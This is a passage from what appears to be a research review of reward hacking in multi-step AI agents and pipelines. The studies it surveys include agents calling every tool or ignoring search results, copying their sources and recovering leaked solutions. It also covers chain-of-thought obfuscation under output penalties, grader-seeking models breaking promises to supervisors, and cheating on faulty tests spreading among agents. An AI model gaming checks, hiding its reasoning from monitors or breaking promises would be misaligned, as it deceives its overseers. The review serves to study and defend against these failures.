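The studies discussed so far relied on gradients that pass directly through the interface. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) comes closer to a modern pipeline because its first step outputs words and learns by RL. That step translates French captions into English, and a second step translates the English into German. Both steps were initially trained to translate from human examples. The first step was then rewarded with the log-probability that the second step assigned to the correct German, while the second step learned to produce that German from whatever English it received. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation.

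| Training on the captions | English message | German result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second step only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both steps, for the German alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Same, plus a reward for plausible English | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Same, plus a reward for matching the picture | 24.8 | 28.1 |

Tuning both steps improved the final German but badly degraded the intermediate English. One English message about an old man in a black jacket repeated "table" many times and left out "man", yet the second step still produced the German word for man. In one trained pair, "punk" came to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human-written English had "child", although nothing in the training text connected the two words.

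Rewarding plausible English restored the grammar but not all of the meaning, since a fluent sentence can describe the wrong picture. Adding a reward for matching the picture helped recover more of the meaning. Surprisingly, both rewards also improved the German. Lee and colleagues think the rewards narrow the search to messages that already make sense, which is especially important when the learner has 20,000 possible words at every position.

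Models trained together can use fluent, accurate sentences to convey a meaning that people can't see. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman trained a speaker to describe one of two pictures so that a listener could pick it out. In one version the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the picture. With both agents' image-recognition networks frozen, the trained listener picked correctly 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When training adjusted those networks too, the trained listener improved to 96% and people fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a person could only guess, but the trained listener picked the right one.

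### The price in accuracy

Training the steps separately reduced performance only slightly where the interface could carry nearly everything the final step needed. Sequential training matched joint training on the x-rays and was about 4 percentage points worse on the birds. In the translation experiment, the system with a frozen first step scored 2 BLEU points lower than the one with both steps tuned for the German alone, and nearly 6 lower than the best joint system. The loss was large only when the designer's list was badly incomplete, as with the 22 bird attributes, where the independent model was 26 points behind the one with extra numbers.

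Nobody in these studies measured how much accuracy is lost by using hard outputs alone, because the clearest successes combined them with independent training. The nearest comparison is a jointly trained bird model in which Koh and colleagues passed on probabilities instead of unbounded scores. Its species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but corrections worked better. Hard outputs limit each answer more than they limit the whole message, since 112 yes-or-no attributes allow $2^{112}$ combinations. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a good deal about the input. The human-written captions were also discrete, yet a speaker and listener that learned together still formed a code.

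Labels or rewards for the individual steps protected their intended meaning with the least loss of performance. They did not reduce accuracy in either module-network comparison, and they improved the German translations. But they preserved meaning only in part wherever the same step was also being trained on the final score, and in concept models a small leak remained even under strong concept supervision.

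## How have search and tool-using agents gamed their intermediate steps?

Researchers have reported gaming at nearly every step of search and tool-using agents, from writing the query to writing the answer. In several cases the agent gamed a process reward rather than the final reward. Scoring a step separately therefore protects it from gaming only if the score is hard to earn without doing the step properly.

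### Queries that copy the question

*SAGE* (unrelated to the earlier work on training data of the same name) describes a model that rewrites questions so that a search engine finds better documents. The model's reward is NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the top ten results rank the relevant documents. *SAGE* first reproduced two older rewriters, DeepRetrieval and DMQR-RAG, and found that RL led the models to return the original question unchanged.

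Copying the original question was the safe choice. On HotpotQA, the search system scored 0.663 with the original questions and 0.637 with rewrites by the untrained 4-billion-parameter model. Developers had trained many strong search systems on these same benchmarks, so even a sensible change of wording could lower the score sharply. DMQR-RAG's prompt also told the model to keep the question if it couldn't improve it. The reproduction of DeepRetrieval ended at 0.668, barely better than no rewriting.

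The researchers wrote a new prompt that encouraged rewriting and subtracted a small penalty $p$ whenever the new query $q$ was identical to the original:

$$r_{\text{final}} = r_{\text{base}} - p\,\mathbb{1}[q = q_{\text{orig}}]$$

With an older style of prompt, the trained model changed 51% of questions and scored 0.671. The new prompt raised these figures to 95% and 0.694. Adding the penalty raised the share of changed questions to 99.8%, but the score slipped to 0.692. All of the gain in score came from the new prompt. The penalty only made unchanged questions rarer, and a model could avoid it by changing a single word.

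Whether copying was gaming is debatable, since a designer should want the rewriter to leave a good question alone. The best evidence of a problem is that better rewrites existed. The full system, which also gives the model five human-written strategies to choose from, reached 0.696 on HotpotQA. On NFCorpus, a set of medical queries, it reached 0.404, compared with 0.368 for the original queries. The older rewriters seem to have converged on copying, which was safe, before finding better rewrites.

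*CoRe* (2026) reports a clearer case from video search. The reward compared a rewritten query's relevance to results users had clicked with its relevance to results they had ignored. During a pilot, the rewriter learned to append clauses naming several things the user might have meant. The relevance model slightly favoured overlapping words, and clicked results tended to cover more topics, so the extra clauses raised their scores more than those of ignored results. The model also cut each query off at a fixed length, so text past the limit was not penalised, and the reward looked normal while the queries kept getting longer. In the iron pipeline, step 2 could do the same by adding "anaemia, ferritin, dose, side effects" to every query.

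### Calling every tool

An agent with many tools also has to choose which to call. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained language models to answer chemistry questions using a pool of tools. A typical question requires the agent to look up a compound's database number, then use it to fetch the compound's molecular weight. The test questions needed 3.15 calls on average, and each training question came with a reference list of the correct calls.

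One experiment rewarded an agent for recall, the share of the reference calls that it made with the right arguments. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way made 18.33 calls per question, about half of them to tools it had already used. It called 98% of the required tools, but only a fifth of its calls were needed. In 97% of attempts it used up its budget without giving an answer, which did not lower its reward because the reward depended only on the calls.

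The remedy was to add precision, the share of the agent's calls that were needed. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The agent that called everything had a precision of 19.7% and a recall of 98.3%, which gives it an F1 score of only 0.33. An agent trained on F1 made 3.06 calls per question and always gave an answer, with 94% precision and 90% recall. Two other rewards with a precision term worked equally well in this respect.

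The fix was unusually clean, but the flaw was also unusually obvious. Dariani and colleagues deliberately left out the usual imitation stage so that only the reward would constrain the agent. The experiment shows what a recall reward allows, but an agent that had first imitated good examples might have taken longer to adopt the shortcut.

The corrected reward still did not depend on the final answer. When RL with this reward followed imitation, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 68.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B but fell from 69.5% to 64.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, even though Llama's choice of tools improved. The test had only 200 questions, so the fall amounts to eleven answers and may be chance. Still, better scores for tool calls did not reliably lead to better answers.

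Lenient grading can cause similar problems. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a language model graded an agent's work and penalised invalid tool calls too lightly, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward. The researchers tightened the checks, shortened the attempts and gave a score of zero to any attempt with a malformed call. Training then stayed stable for the next 100 steps, but because they made all three changes at once, it is hard to tell which one mattered.

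Coding agents in the same project also used their tools competently to recover finished solutions from a codebase's version history, leftover build folders and cached packages. In one early run, they did this in 12% of all attempts on one set of tasks and in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. The researchers removed the leaked solutions and protected the test files. A web search agent that trains on published questions could find their answers in much the same way.

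### Searching without using the results

Developers sometimes require an agent to search before it can earn a positive reward. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a search agent must make at least two successful tool calls to get one, and malformed calls can halve it. The paper acknowledges that this confirms only that the calls ran. An agent can still make two pointless searches and answer from memory, so the researchers read transcripts to look for such cases.

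Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this behaviour tool-call hacking. The agent makes well-formed calls and gives correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't causally depend on what the tools return. The usual reward for research agents permits this:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ checks that the calls are well formed, $R_{\text{answer}}$ checks the final answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Neither check depends on whether the agent used the documents it found, so the agent ends up running searches that don't affect its answer.

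Ma and colleagues describe two signs of the problem. One is that the agent comes to rely on only a few tools. They retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools and the usual reward. Web search then made up 94.6% of its calls, while the browser, which reads the pages a search finds, made up 3.2%. On five of seven question sets, this agent did worse than the version with web tools only. But a strong preference for one tool is weak evidence of gaming, because web search might be the most useful tool, or the agent might have explored too little to learn what the others were for.

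The other sign is reasoning that ignores what the tools return. Ma and colleagues replaced the text of tool responses with the word "content", and DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found what it was searching for and planned its next check. This is much more direct evidence, but they print only one example. They report that the pattern was consistent but give no rate, so it is unclear how often the agent ignored real documents.

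The remedy gives every retrieved item an identifier and requires the agent to state, after each tool response, whether the response helped and, if so, which items it relied on. Three rewards use these declarations.

**Citation.** Each declaration earns +1 if it is well formed and consistent and the cited items exist, and −1 otherwise. For a run with $T$ reasoning steps, the reward is the average over all steps after the first:

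$$R_{\text{cite}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} R^{t}_{\text{cite}}$$

This only checks the bookkeeping. An agent that cited retrieved items at random would get full marks.

**Sensitivity to evidence.** The training system picks one step with a valid declaration and changes its evidence:

$$R_{\text{pt}} = s\,(q' - q)$$

Here $q$ is the probability the agent gave to "this helped" with the real evidence, and $q'$ is the probability with the altered evidence. If the agent had called the response helpful, the system replaces the cited items with off-topic text and sets $s = -1$. An agent whose probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2 receives 0.7, while a drop to 0.85 receives only 0.05. If the agent had called the response unhelpful, the system inserts an invented passage that looks relevant and sets $s = +1$, so the agent should become more confident that the response helped.

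This reward is the most original of the three, and it would catch an agent that declares every document helpful without reading it. But it only tests the agent's assessment of the documents, so an agent could learn to assess them properly and still answer from memory. The invented passage also doesn't have to be true, so the reward teaches the agent to recognise whether a document is relevant, but not whether it is reliable.

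**Support for the answer.** A judge model scores from 0 to 1 how well the cited items support the final answer, and the score is 0 if the agent cited nothing validly. Training mixes this with a score for correctness:

$$R_a = \alpha R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{correct}}, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\big(\kappa(\tau - \bar c)\big)$$

Here $\bar c$ is a running average of correctness, $\tau$ is a threshold, $\kappa$ controls how sharply the weighting shifts around $\tau$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The reward depends mainly on support while the agent is mostly wrong, and shifts toward correctness as the agent improves. The total reward is the average of $R_{\text{cite}}$, $R_{\text{pt}}$ and $R_a$, or −1 if the overall format is invalid.

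The table compares F1 scores. "Imitation only" is the same model trained to copy GPT-5's demonstrations in the new format, without RL. The two outcome-trained agents are versions of DeepResearcher.

| Question set | Imitation only | Outcome reward, web tools | Outcome reward, all tools | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.2 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 54.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 37.6 | 59.7 | 61.2 | 68.3 |
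| Natural Questions | 35.9 | 39.6 | 37.9 | 45.5 |
| TriviaQA | 51.3 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 77.6 |
| MuSiQue | 11.2 | 27.1 | 23.0 | 29.0 |
| Bamboogle | 33.3 | 71.0 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| PopQA | 37.2 | 48.5 | 51.1 | 55.7 |

Imitation alone scored lowest on all seven sets, so the RL helped. With the same tools, Proof-of-Use beat the outcome-trained agent on every set, by 0.6 to 7.6 points. Its advantage was small on TriviaQA and Bamboogle, where the agent with only web tools beat both. Search-R1 also scored slightly higher than Proof-of-Use on HotpotQA, at 55.9. The comparison between Proof-of-Use and the outcome-trained agent is imperfect, because Proof-of-Use started from the GPT-5 demonstrations and the other agent was trained from scratch.

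Proof-of-Use looks better when a model judges correctness than when answers are scored by F1. On TriviaQA, for example, it is 0.8 points behind the agent with web tools on F1 but 4.6 points ahead when a model judges. GPT-4o-mini judged answers during training, and the paper's description suggests that it also graded the tests. If so, part of the advantage could come from training the agent to give answers that GPT-4o-mini tends to accept.

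Ma and colleagues also gave the agents an irrelevant tool. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, this lowered the score of DeepResearcher with web tools from 38.9 to 31.8, while Proof-of-Use fell only from 45.6 to 43.9. On a second biomedical set, DeepResearcher fell from 42.1 to 37.6 and Proof-of-Use from 48.7 to 48.3. These results fit the idea that an agent that assesses each response should abandon a useless tool sooner. However, Proof-of-Use had trained with more kinds of tool, which could also have made it less likely to waste calls on a new one.

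A more direct test of whether an agent needs its tools is to take them away. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) did this with agents that work on both images and text. Most of their tool calls came on questions that a version without tools answered correctly. This was true even of many calls that a judge model had labelled as genuine contributions. A judge can tell that a document contains the answer, but not whether the agent could have answered without it.

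Rewards can at least reduce the waste. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) trained a similar kind of agent to make only calls that supply necessary evidence. Redundant calls fell from 13.5% to 1.0% of the calls a judge examined. The most common remaining fault was choosing the wrong tool.

### Answers that copy their sources

Rewarding an answer for being supported by its sources can also be gamed. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studies long answers written from retrieved passages, which is the job of step 5 in the iron pipeline. A common reward for this task is faithfulness, the share of sentences that a checking model finds supported by the passages. The easiest way for a model to write supported sentences is to copy them from the passages.

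Let $\rho$ be the share of sentences in an answer that the model copied, $s_c$ the share of copied sentences that are supported, and $s_a$ the same share for sentences the model wrote itself. The reward is then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one collection of human-labelled answers, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the others. At those rates, a model could raise its score from 0.878 to 0.981 by copying every sentence instead of none, without becoming any more reliable when it writes in its own words.

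Pham and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on this reward with GRPO, then tried two common defences, a penalty for drifting from the starting model and an added penalty for copying. In the table, an "empty" sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column gives the share of reference answers that the response contained.

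| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With drift and copying penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

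Without a penalty, the model learned to copy a short passage and stop. With a drift penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but the model refused more than twice as often and wrote more empty sentences. With both the drift penalty and a copying penalty, it refused nearly two-thirds of the questions. In every case the reward rose while the answers became less informative. The researchers noticed only because they measured copying, length, emptiness and refusals separately.

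GRPO made matters worse by giving every sentence in an answer the same weight. Among the sentences whose probability it changed, it raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied ones, 75.5% of those that the model had written itself and supported, and 58.8% of the empty ones. The update barely distinguished good sentences from bad ones, so the credit assignment problem also occurs within a single step.

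The remedy therefore scores each sentence on its own. Sentence $y_s$ earns

$$r_s = \mathbb{1}[c(y_s) < \tau]\;\mathbb{1}[g(y_s, q) < \kappa]\;\phi\big(g(y_s, P)\big), \qquad \phi(p) = \max\Big\{0,\ 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln \kappa}\Big\}$$

$c(y_s)$ is the share of words in $y_s$ that fall in runs of at least five words copied from the passages. $g$ is the checker's probability that a given text, either the question $q$ or the passages $P$, supports the sentence. The thresholds $\tau$ and $\kappa$ are both 0.5. A sentence gets no credit if the model copied at least half of it, if the question alone supports it, or if the passages don't support it. Otherwise, the credit grows with the checker's confidence, so a probability of 0.9 gives a credit of about 0.85.

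Training then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers sampled for that question:

$$a_s = \frac{r_s - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sentences' credits, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A sentence with no credit gets the lowest weight in the group, and that weight is negative if any other sentence earned credit, so a copied sentence can no longer benefit from being in a good answer.

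Pham and colleagues tested this on four models and five sets of questions. Among sentences the models wrote themselves, the median drop in the share that were unsupported was 38%, and the median rise in the number that were supported was 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals fell in all twenty combinations. A separate model measured the errors, but people also judged fewer of one model's sentences to be unsupported, from 33.2% before training to 24.8% after. When the researchers removed the test for copying, the models started copying again.

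Overall quality improved less. Two judge models rated the new answers about equal to those of the untrained model. People preferred the new answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the old one in 12. The method doesn't reward declining to answer, which matters for step 6 of the iron pipeline, and the trained models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer. The copying test compares strings of words, so it counts a close paraphrase as original writing, but the trained models wrote fewer near-copies in 17 of the 20 combinations.

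Other reward designs can also favour copying from the source. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents partly on a citation score, and its instructions to the judge describe a fully supported statement as "almost identical" to the source. The support reward in Proof-of-Use would also favour copying, but its questions have short answers, so there is little to copy. In step 4, copying is desirable because the step's job is to quote. The danger there is selective quotation, which WebGPT's developers feared and a test for copying would miss.

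### Database queries that are right by luck

Some pipelines look up facts in a database, and one step turns the question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Training can run the query and compare the result with the right answer. This check has still left room for gaming, although it seems more trustworthy than a judge's opinion.

Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, gave a query 1 point for running, up to 100 more for a partly correct result and another 1,000 for an exact one. Asked for the city where an athlete had won the most medals, the model CodeGemma learned to return every row about that athlete, which earned 101 points. It then reused the query for other questions, changing only the name. The researchers found this by reading its queries and didn't test a fix. A second model, SQLCoder, never learned to do this under the same reward.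 Its share of exact answers rose from 31% to 50%, while CodeGemma's stayed at about 49%.

The 1,000-point bonus probably did little to favor exact answers. The researchers sampled two queries per question and trained with GRPO, which rescales the scores within each group. The higher-scoring query in a pair therefore gets the same weight whether it leads by one point or by a thousand. When neither query was exact, one that returned everything could score higher and receive that full weight.

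A wrong query can also earn full reward by accident. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked how many customers had bought groceries in 2025 but counted orders instead. In the training database each of these customers had placed one order, so both counts were 10 and the agent got full reward. In an altered copy, where two customers had placed five orders between them, the right answer was 12 and the agent's query returned 15.

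Their remedy is to run the final query on the original database and on a few hidden copies. If $C_k$ is 1 when the query's result matches the reference query's result on database $k$, and 0 otherwise, the strict reward is

$$R = \prod_{k=0}^{K} C_k$$

where database 0 is the original. Before using this for training, the researchers tested it on thousands of queries whose quality they already knew. The ordinary reward gave full marks to 29.5% of queries with realistic bugs and to 54.1% of deliberate cheats, such as a query with the answer typed into it. Hidden copies cut these figures to 16.8% and 1.9% without rejecting any of 2,847 correct queries. A single larger database caught more of the bugs but still accepted every query with the answer typed in.

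The better reward did not train a better agent. Rai and colleagues ran GRPO three times with each reward on a 3.35-billion-parameter model. For the reward with hidden copies, they used the average match across the copies instead of the strict product. Agents trained with it were right in 8.4% of test attempts, compared with 11.7% for the ordinary reward. The difference ranged from −7.2 to +1.2 points between runs, so it could easily be chance. On Spider, a public benchmark, the agents trained with hidden copies did better by 1.6 points, which was also within the variation between runs. The researchers think the rewards were too similar in practice, since they differed on only 5% to 7% of attempts. The agent rarely used the loophole, so closing it changed little.

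### When honest work scores higher

In a pilot, Rai and colleagues planted a shortcut to see whether training would spread its use. To each database, they added a table of saved reports containing the right answers to half of the questions about that database. The model never read the table on its own, so they included the shortcut in 35 of 353 demonstrations. After being trained to imitate the demonstrations, the model read the table in 16.9% of test attempts.

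With the ordinary reward, reading the table fell to 2.1% of attempts, almost as low as the 1.5% reached with hidden copies, which never rewarded it. Under the ordinary reward, attempts that read the table averaged 0.65, while other attempts averaged 0.88. Training therefore favoured honest work, as the update rule for a two-step pipeline predicts. The pilot was a single run of 60 steps, and the shortcut worked on only half the questions. It refutes the claim that RL on outcomes always leads to gaming, but it can't show how often a shortcut would spread if it were rewarded more than honest work.

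Agents learn to cheat much faster on hard questions than on easy ones, because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others at the same question. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts and one of them cheats successfully. If six of the seven honest attempts also succeed, GRPO gives the cheating attempt a weight of about +0.38. If all seven fail, the weight is about +2.65, seven times as much.

Another run in the same study fits this. Rai and colleagues trained the model on 36 hard questions, where most of its successes were lucky matches. With the ordinary reward, the share of attempts that succeeded by luck rose from 59% to 73% during training. With hidden copies, it stayed at about 53%. On the main set of questions, where honest success was common, lucky matches became rarer under both rewards.

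*Kevin* (2025) describes the same pattern in models trained to write fast code for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the existing implementation it was supposed to improve on. Its own attempts usually failed, so the copies were likely the only solutions that earned a reward. The researchers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, which could do more of the work itself, but on some tasks it rewrote only the simple operations and used the existing library for the ones that needed the most computation. They then gave zero reward to any solution that called the library's operations.

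## Does the damage stay in the step that was optimized?

Suppose a developer tunes only the query writer of the iron pipeline, and it picks up a bad habit. The other steps can change too, because they may run on the same weights as the query writer and because they read text that depends on its queries. How often step $k$ passes on the message $m_k$ depends on both:

$$P(m_k) = \sum_h d_k(h)\,\pi_k(m_k \mid h)$$

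Here $d_k(h)$ is how often step $k$ receives input $h$, and $\pi_k$ is its rule for responding. Training another step changes $\pi_k$ only if the two steps share weights, but it can change $d_k$ even if they don't.

A developer can tell these effects apart by saving a few hundred of the checker's inputs before training and rerunning the checker on them afterward. If its verdicts differ, the change came through its weights. If the verdicts match but the checker approves more drafts in use, the drafts have changed.

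### Steps that share weights

Suppose steps $j$ and $k$ share weights, and the update for step $j$ moves the shared parameters $\theta$ by a small amount $\eta g_j$. Any measurable habit $T_k$ of step $k$, such as how often the checker approves a draft, then changes by about

$$\Delta T_k \approx \eta\, g_j \cdot \nabla_\theta T_k$$

When the steps share weights, this effect is zero only if the update happens to point in a direction that doesn't affect the habit. Steps with similar jobs, such as extracting passages and checking a draft against them, probably use many of the same weights in similar ways. The effect can be good, since a model that learns to read studies more carefully in step 4 may also do so in step 6. When the steps have separate weights, the update doesn't change step $k$'s parameters, so the effect is zero.

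A search agent like Search-R1 does everything with one model, so it has no such separation. Keeping the steps separate means training and storing more models, but Zeng and colleagues showed in their comparison that it doesn't have to lower accuracy.

### A penalty on the output that changed the reasoning

The most direct test of this kind of spread treats a single language model as a two-step pipeline, in which the model writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, and then gives an output. Developers use a monitor, usually another model, to look for misbehaviour in the reasoning. OpenAI had found that penalising a model for what the monitor detects there can teach it to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, and recommended penalising only what a monitor finds in the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2026) tests whether penalising only the output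 also changes the reasoning.

Call the question $x$, the reasoning $c$ and the output $y$. The reward has two parts, $R_{\text{task}}$ for solving the task and $R_{\text{pen}}$, which is negative when the output contains something unwanted. Neither part scores the reasoning. The usual policy-gradient rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{pen}})\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big)\Big]$$

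When multiplied out, this contains the penalty twice, and each occurrence corresponds to one of the two mechanisms that Drori and colleagues propose.

**Earlier text gets credit for later text.** The term $R_{\text{pen}}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x)$ makes reasoning more probable if an unpenalised output tends to follow it. The output depends on the reasoning, so reasoning that looks harmless can lead to output that looks harmless, and training then reinforces both. The same thing could happen in the iron pipeline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training subtracts 1 whenever step 5 writes a hedged answer. Step 5 hedges 60% of the time when step 4 quotes the trial that found no benefit, and 20% of the time when step 4 leaves it out. If step 4 trains on the same total reward, leaving the trial out raises its average reward by 0.4, even though no part of the reward is computed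 from the passages.

**Habits can spread through shared weights.** The term $R_{\text{pen}}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$ applies only to the output tokens. But the same weights also produce the reasoning, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to make everything it writes look safe.

Drori and colleagues tried a remedy for each mechanism. One uses separate models, a "mind" that writes the reasoning and a "face" that reads it and writes the output. This stops the habit from spreading through the weights, but the mind is still rewarded or penalized for what the face writes. The other remedy, reward targeting, deletes the term that applies the output penalty to the reasoning. The reasoning is then trained only on task success, but if one model writes both parts, a habit learned in the output can still spread to the reasoning. Stopping both mechanisms therefore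 requires both remedies.

They tested the remedies in three settings, averaging ten training runs for each condition.

| Setting | What the penalty targeted in the output | Effect on the reasoning | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle in a computer terminal, 8-billion-parameter model | Mentioning the file that held the answer | Fewer mentions, though the model still used the file | Mentions returned and the reward stayed high |
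| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial, 14-billion-parameter model | Writing out the expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | It mostly returned, with the same reward |
| Questions with the answer given in a hint, 4-billion-parameter model | Mentioning the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | Mentions returned, but the reward fell almost to zero |

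In the terminal and hint settings, the researchers randomised the answers so that the model could succeed reliably only by using the file or the hint. When the reasoning stopped mentioning either one, the model was therefore still using it, and a monitor reading the reasoning would miss this. But in the derivative setting, the model can factor a derivative without expanding it. The penalty on the output changed how the model worked there, which is a side effect but not concealment.

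The paper reports that the remedies improve both monitoring and task performance compared with ordinary training. On the hint questions, however, each remedy alone kept the reasoning informative but lowered the reward, and the model trained with both received almost no reward. Separating two steps can therefore prevent them from learning the task at all, at least in small models.

The reasoning lost only details that the model didn't need to write down to succeed. Earlier experiments had found that models don't seem to hide reasoning when they have to write it down to solve the problem. This suggests that a message between pipeline steps is safer if the next step can't do its job without it. For example, the next step needs the numbers of the chosen documents, but it can work without a sentence explaining the choice.

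### Learning to please the grader

Not mentioning a hint is a narrow habit, but a model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and provide that, which it can do in any task with a grader. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves like one that aims to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

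Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes. They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers coding style $f$ and the company's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses style $f$:

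$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_G}{1-p_G} - \ln\frac{p_L}{1-p_L}$$

$p_G$ is the rate of style $f$ in the copy whose documents say the grader wants it, and $p_L$ is the rate in the copy whose documents say the leadership does. A positive $\Delta$ means the model follows the grader's preference more than the leadership's. Using log-odds keeps the measure sensitive when a rate is close to 0 or 1.

The documents give the two authorities opposing wishes because, in early trials that described only one authority's wishes, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been unreliable, because some models recognised such a prompt as a test and chose whatever they thought the evaluators hoped to see.

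To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the company's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The original model had already favoured the grader, which may explain this.

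They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader, whether it conflicted with the users, the leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear on short programming problems, but the evidence was mixed on two other evaluations, including realistic agent tasks.

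A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale. The late checkpoint had broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents did not cause that high rate. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that its honesty depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward.

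Learning to game rewards seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preferred style. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that other researchers had trained to game its rewards. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the same kind of training raised the average shift from 2 points to 15.

These are measurements, but the rise during training comes from a single run at one company. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL. The effect did not appear, so RL on outcomes doesn't always make a model more attentive to its grader. The amount or kind of RL may explain why the results differ.

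Højmark and colleagues expect further RL to make the problem worse, because tracking the grader earns reward in so many environments. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from several organisations, formalise this kind of argument mathematically in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a given trait more or less common, and they have tested it on real training runs. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

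Simple arithmetic shows why this is plausible. If 100,000 attempts are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 10,000 chances to earn reward. With 1,000 environments, it gets 100. A strategy that works everywhere gets 100,000 chances in both cases. This fits Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiment, where a wrong answer stayed common only if the grader accepted it on every problem.

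A separate toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same prediction. In it, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if that reasoning is very rare at the start. The variety needed follows roughly a power law in this initial rarity. A toy model can show that the argument is consistent, but not how rare such reasoning is in a real system or how much variety would be enough.

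In a pipeline, a model trained to write queries might learn to target whatever its grader rewards, then do the same when it acts as the checker. No experiment here tested this. Højmark and colleagues studied whole models, mainly on coding tasks, and caution that a model may take its grader into account in one kind of task but not in another. Using separate weights for the query writer and the checker is an easy precaution against an effect that could be large and would be hard to see in the checker's scores.

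### Copying through messages

Separate weights don't help if a step picks up a habit from what it reads. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, which ran on released models whose weights stayed fixed.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

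Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file. The file showed the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In the first round, a third of the team agents cheated even though the file was still empty and contained no example of cheating. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of team agents with an empty file, only 4 of 68 did.

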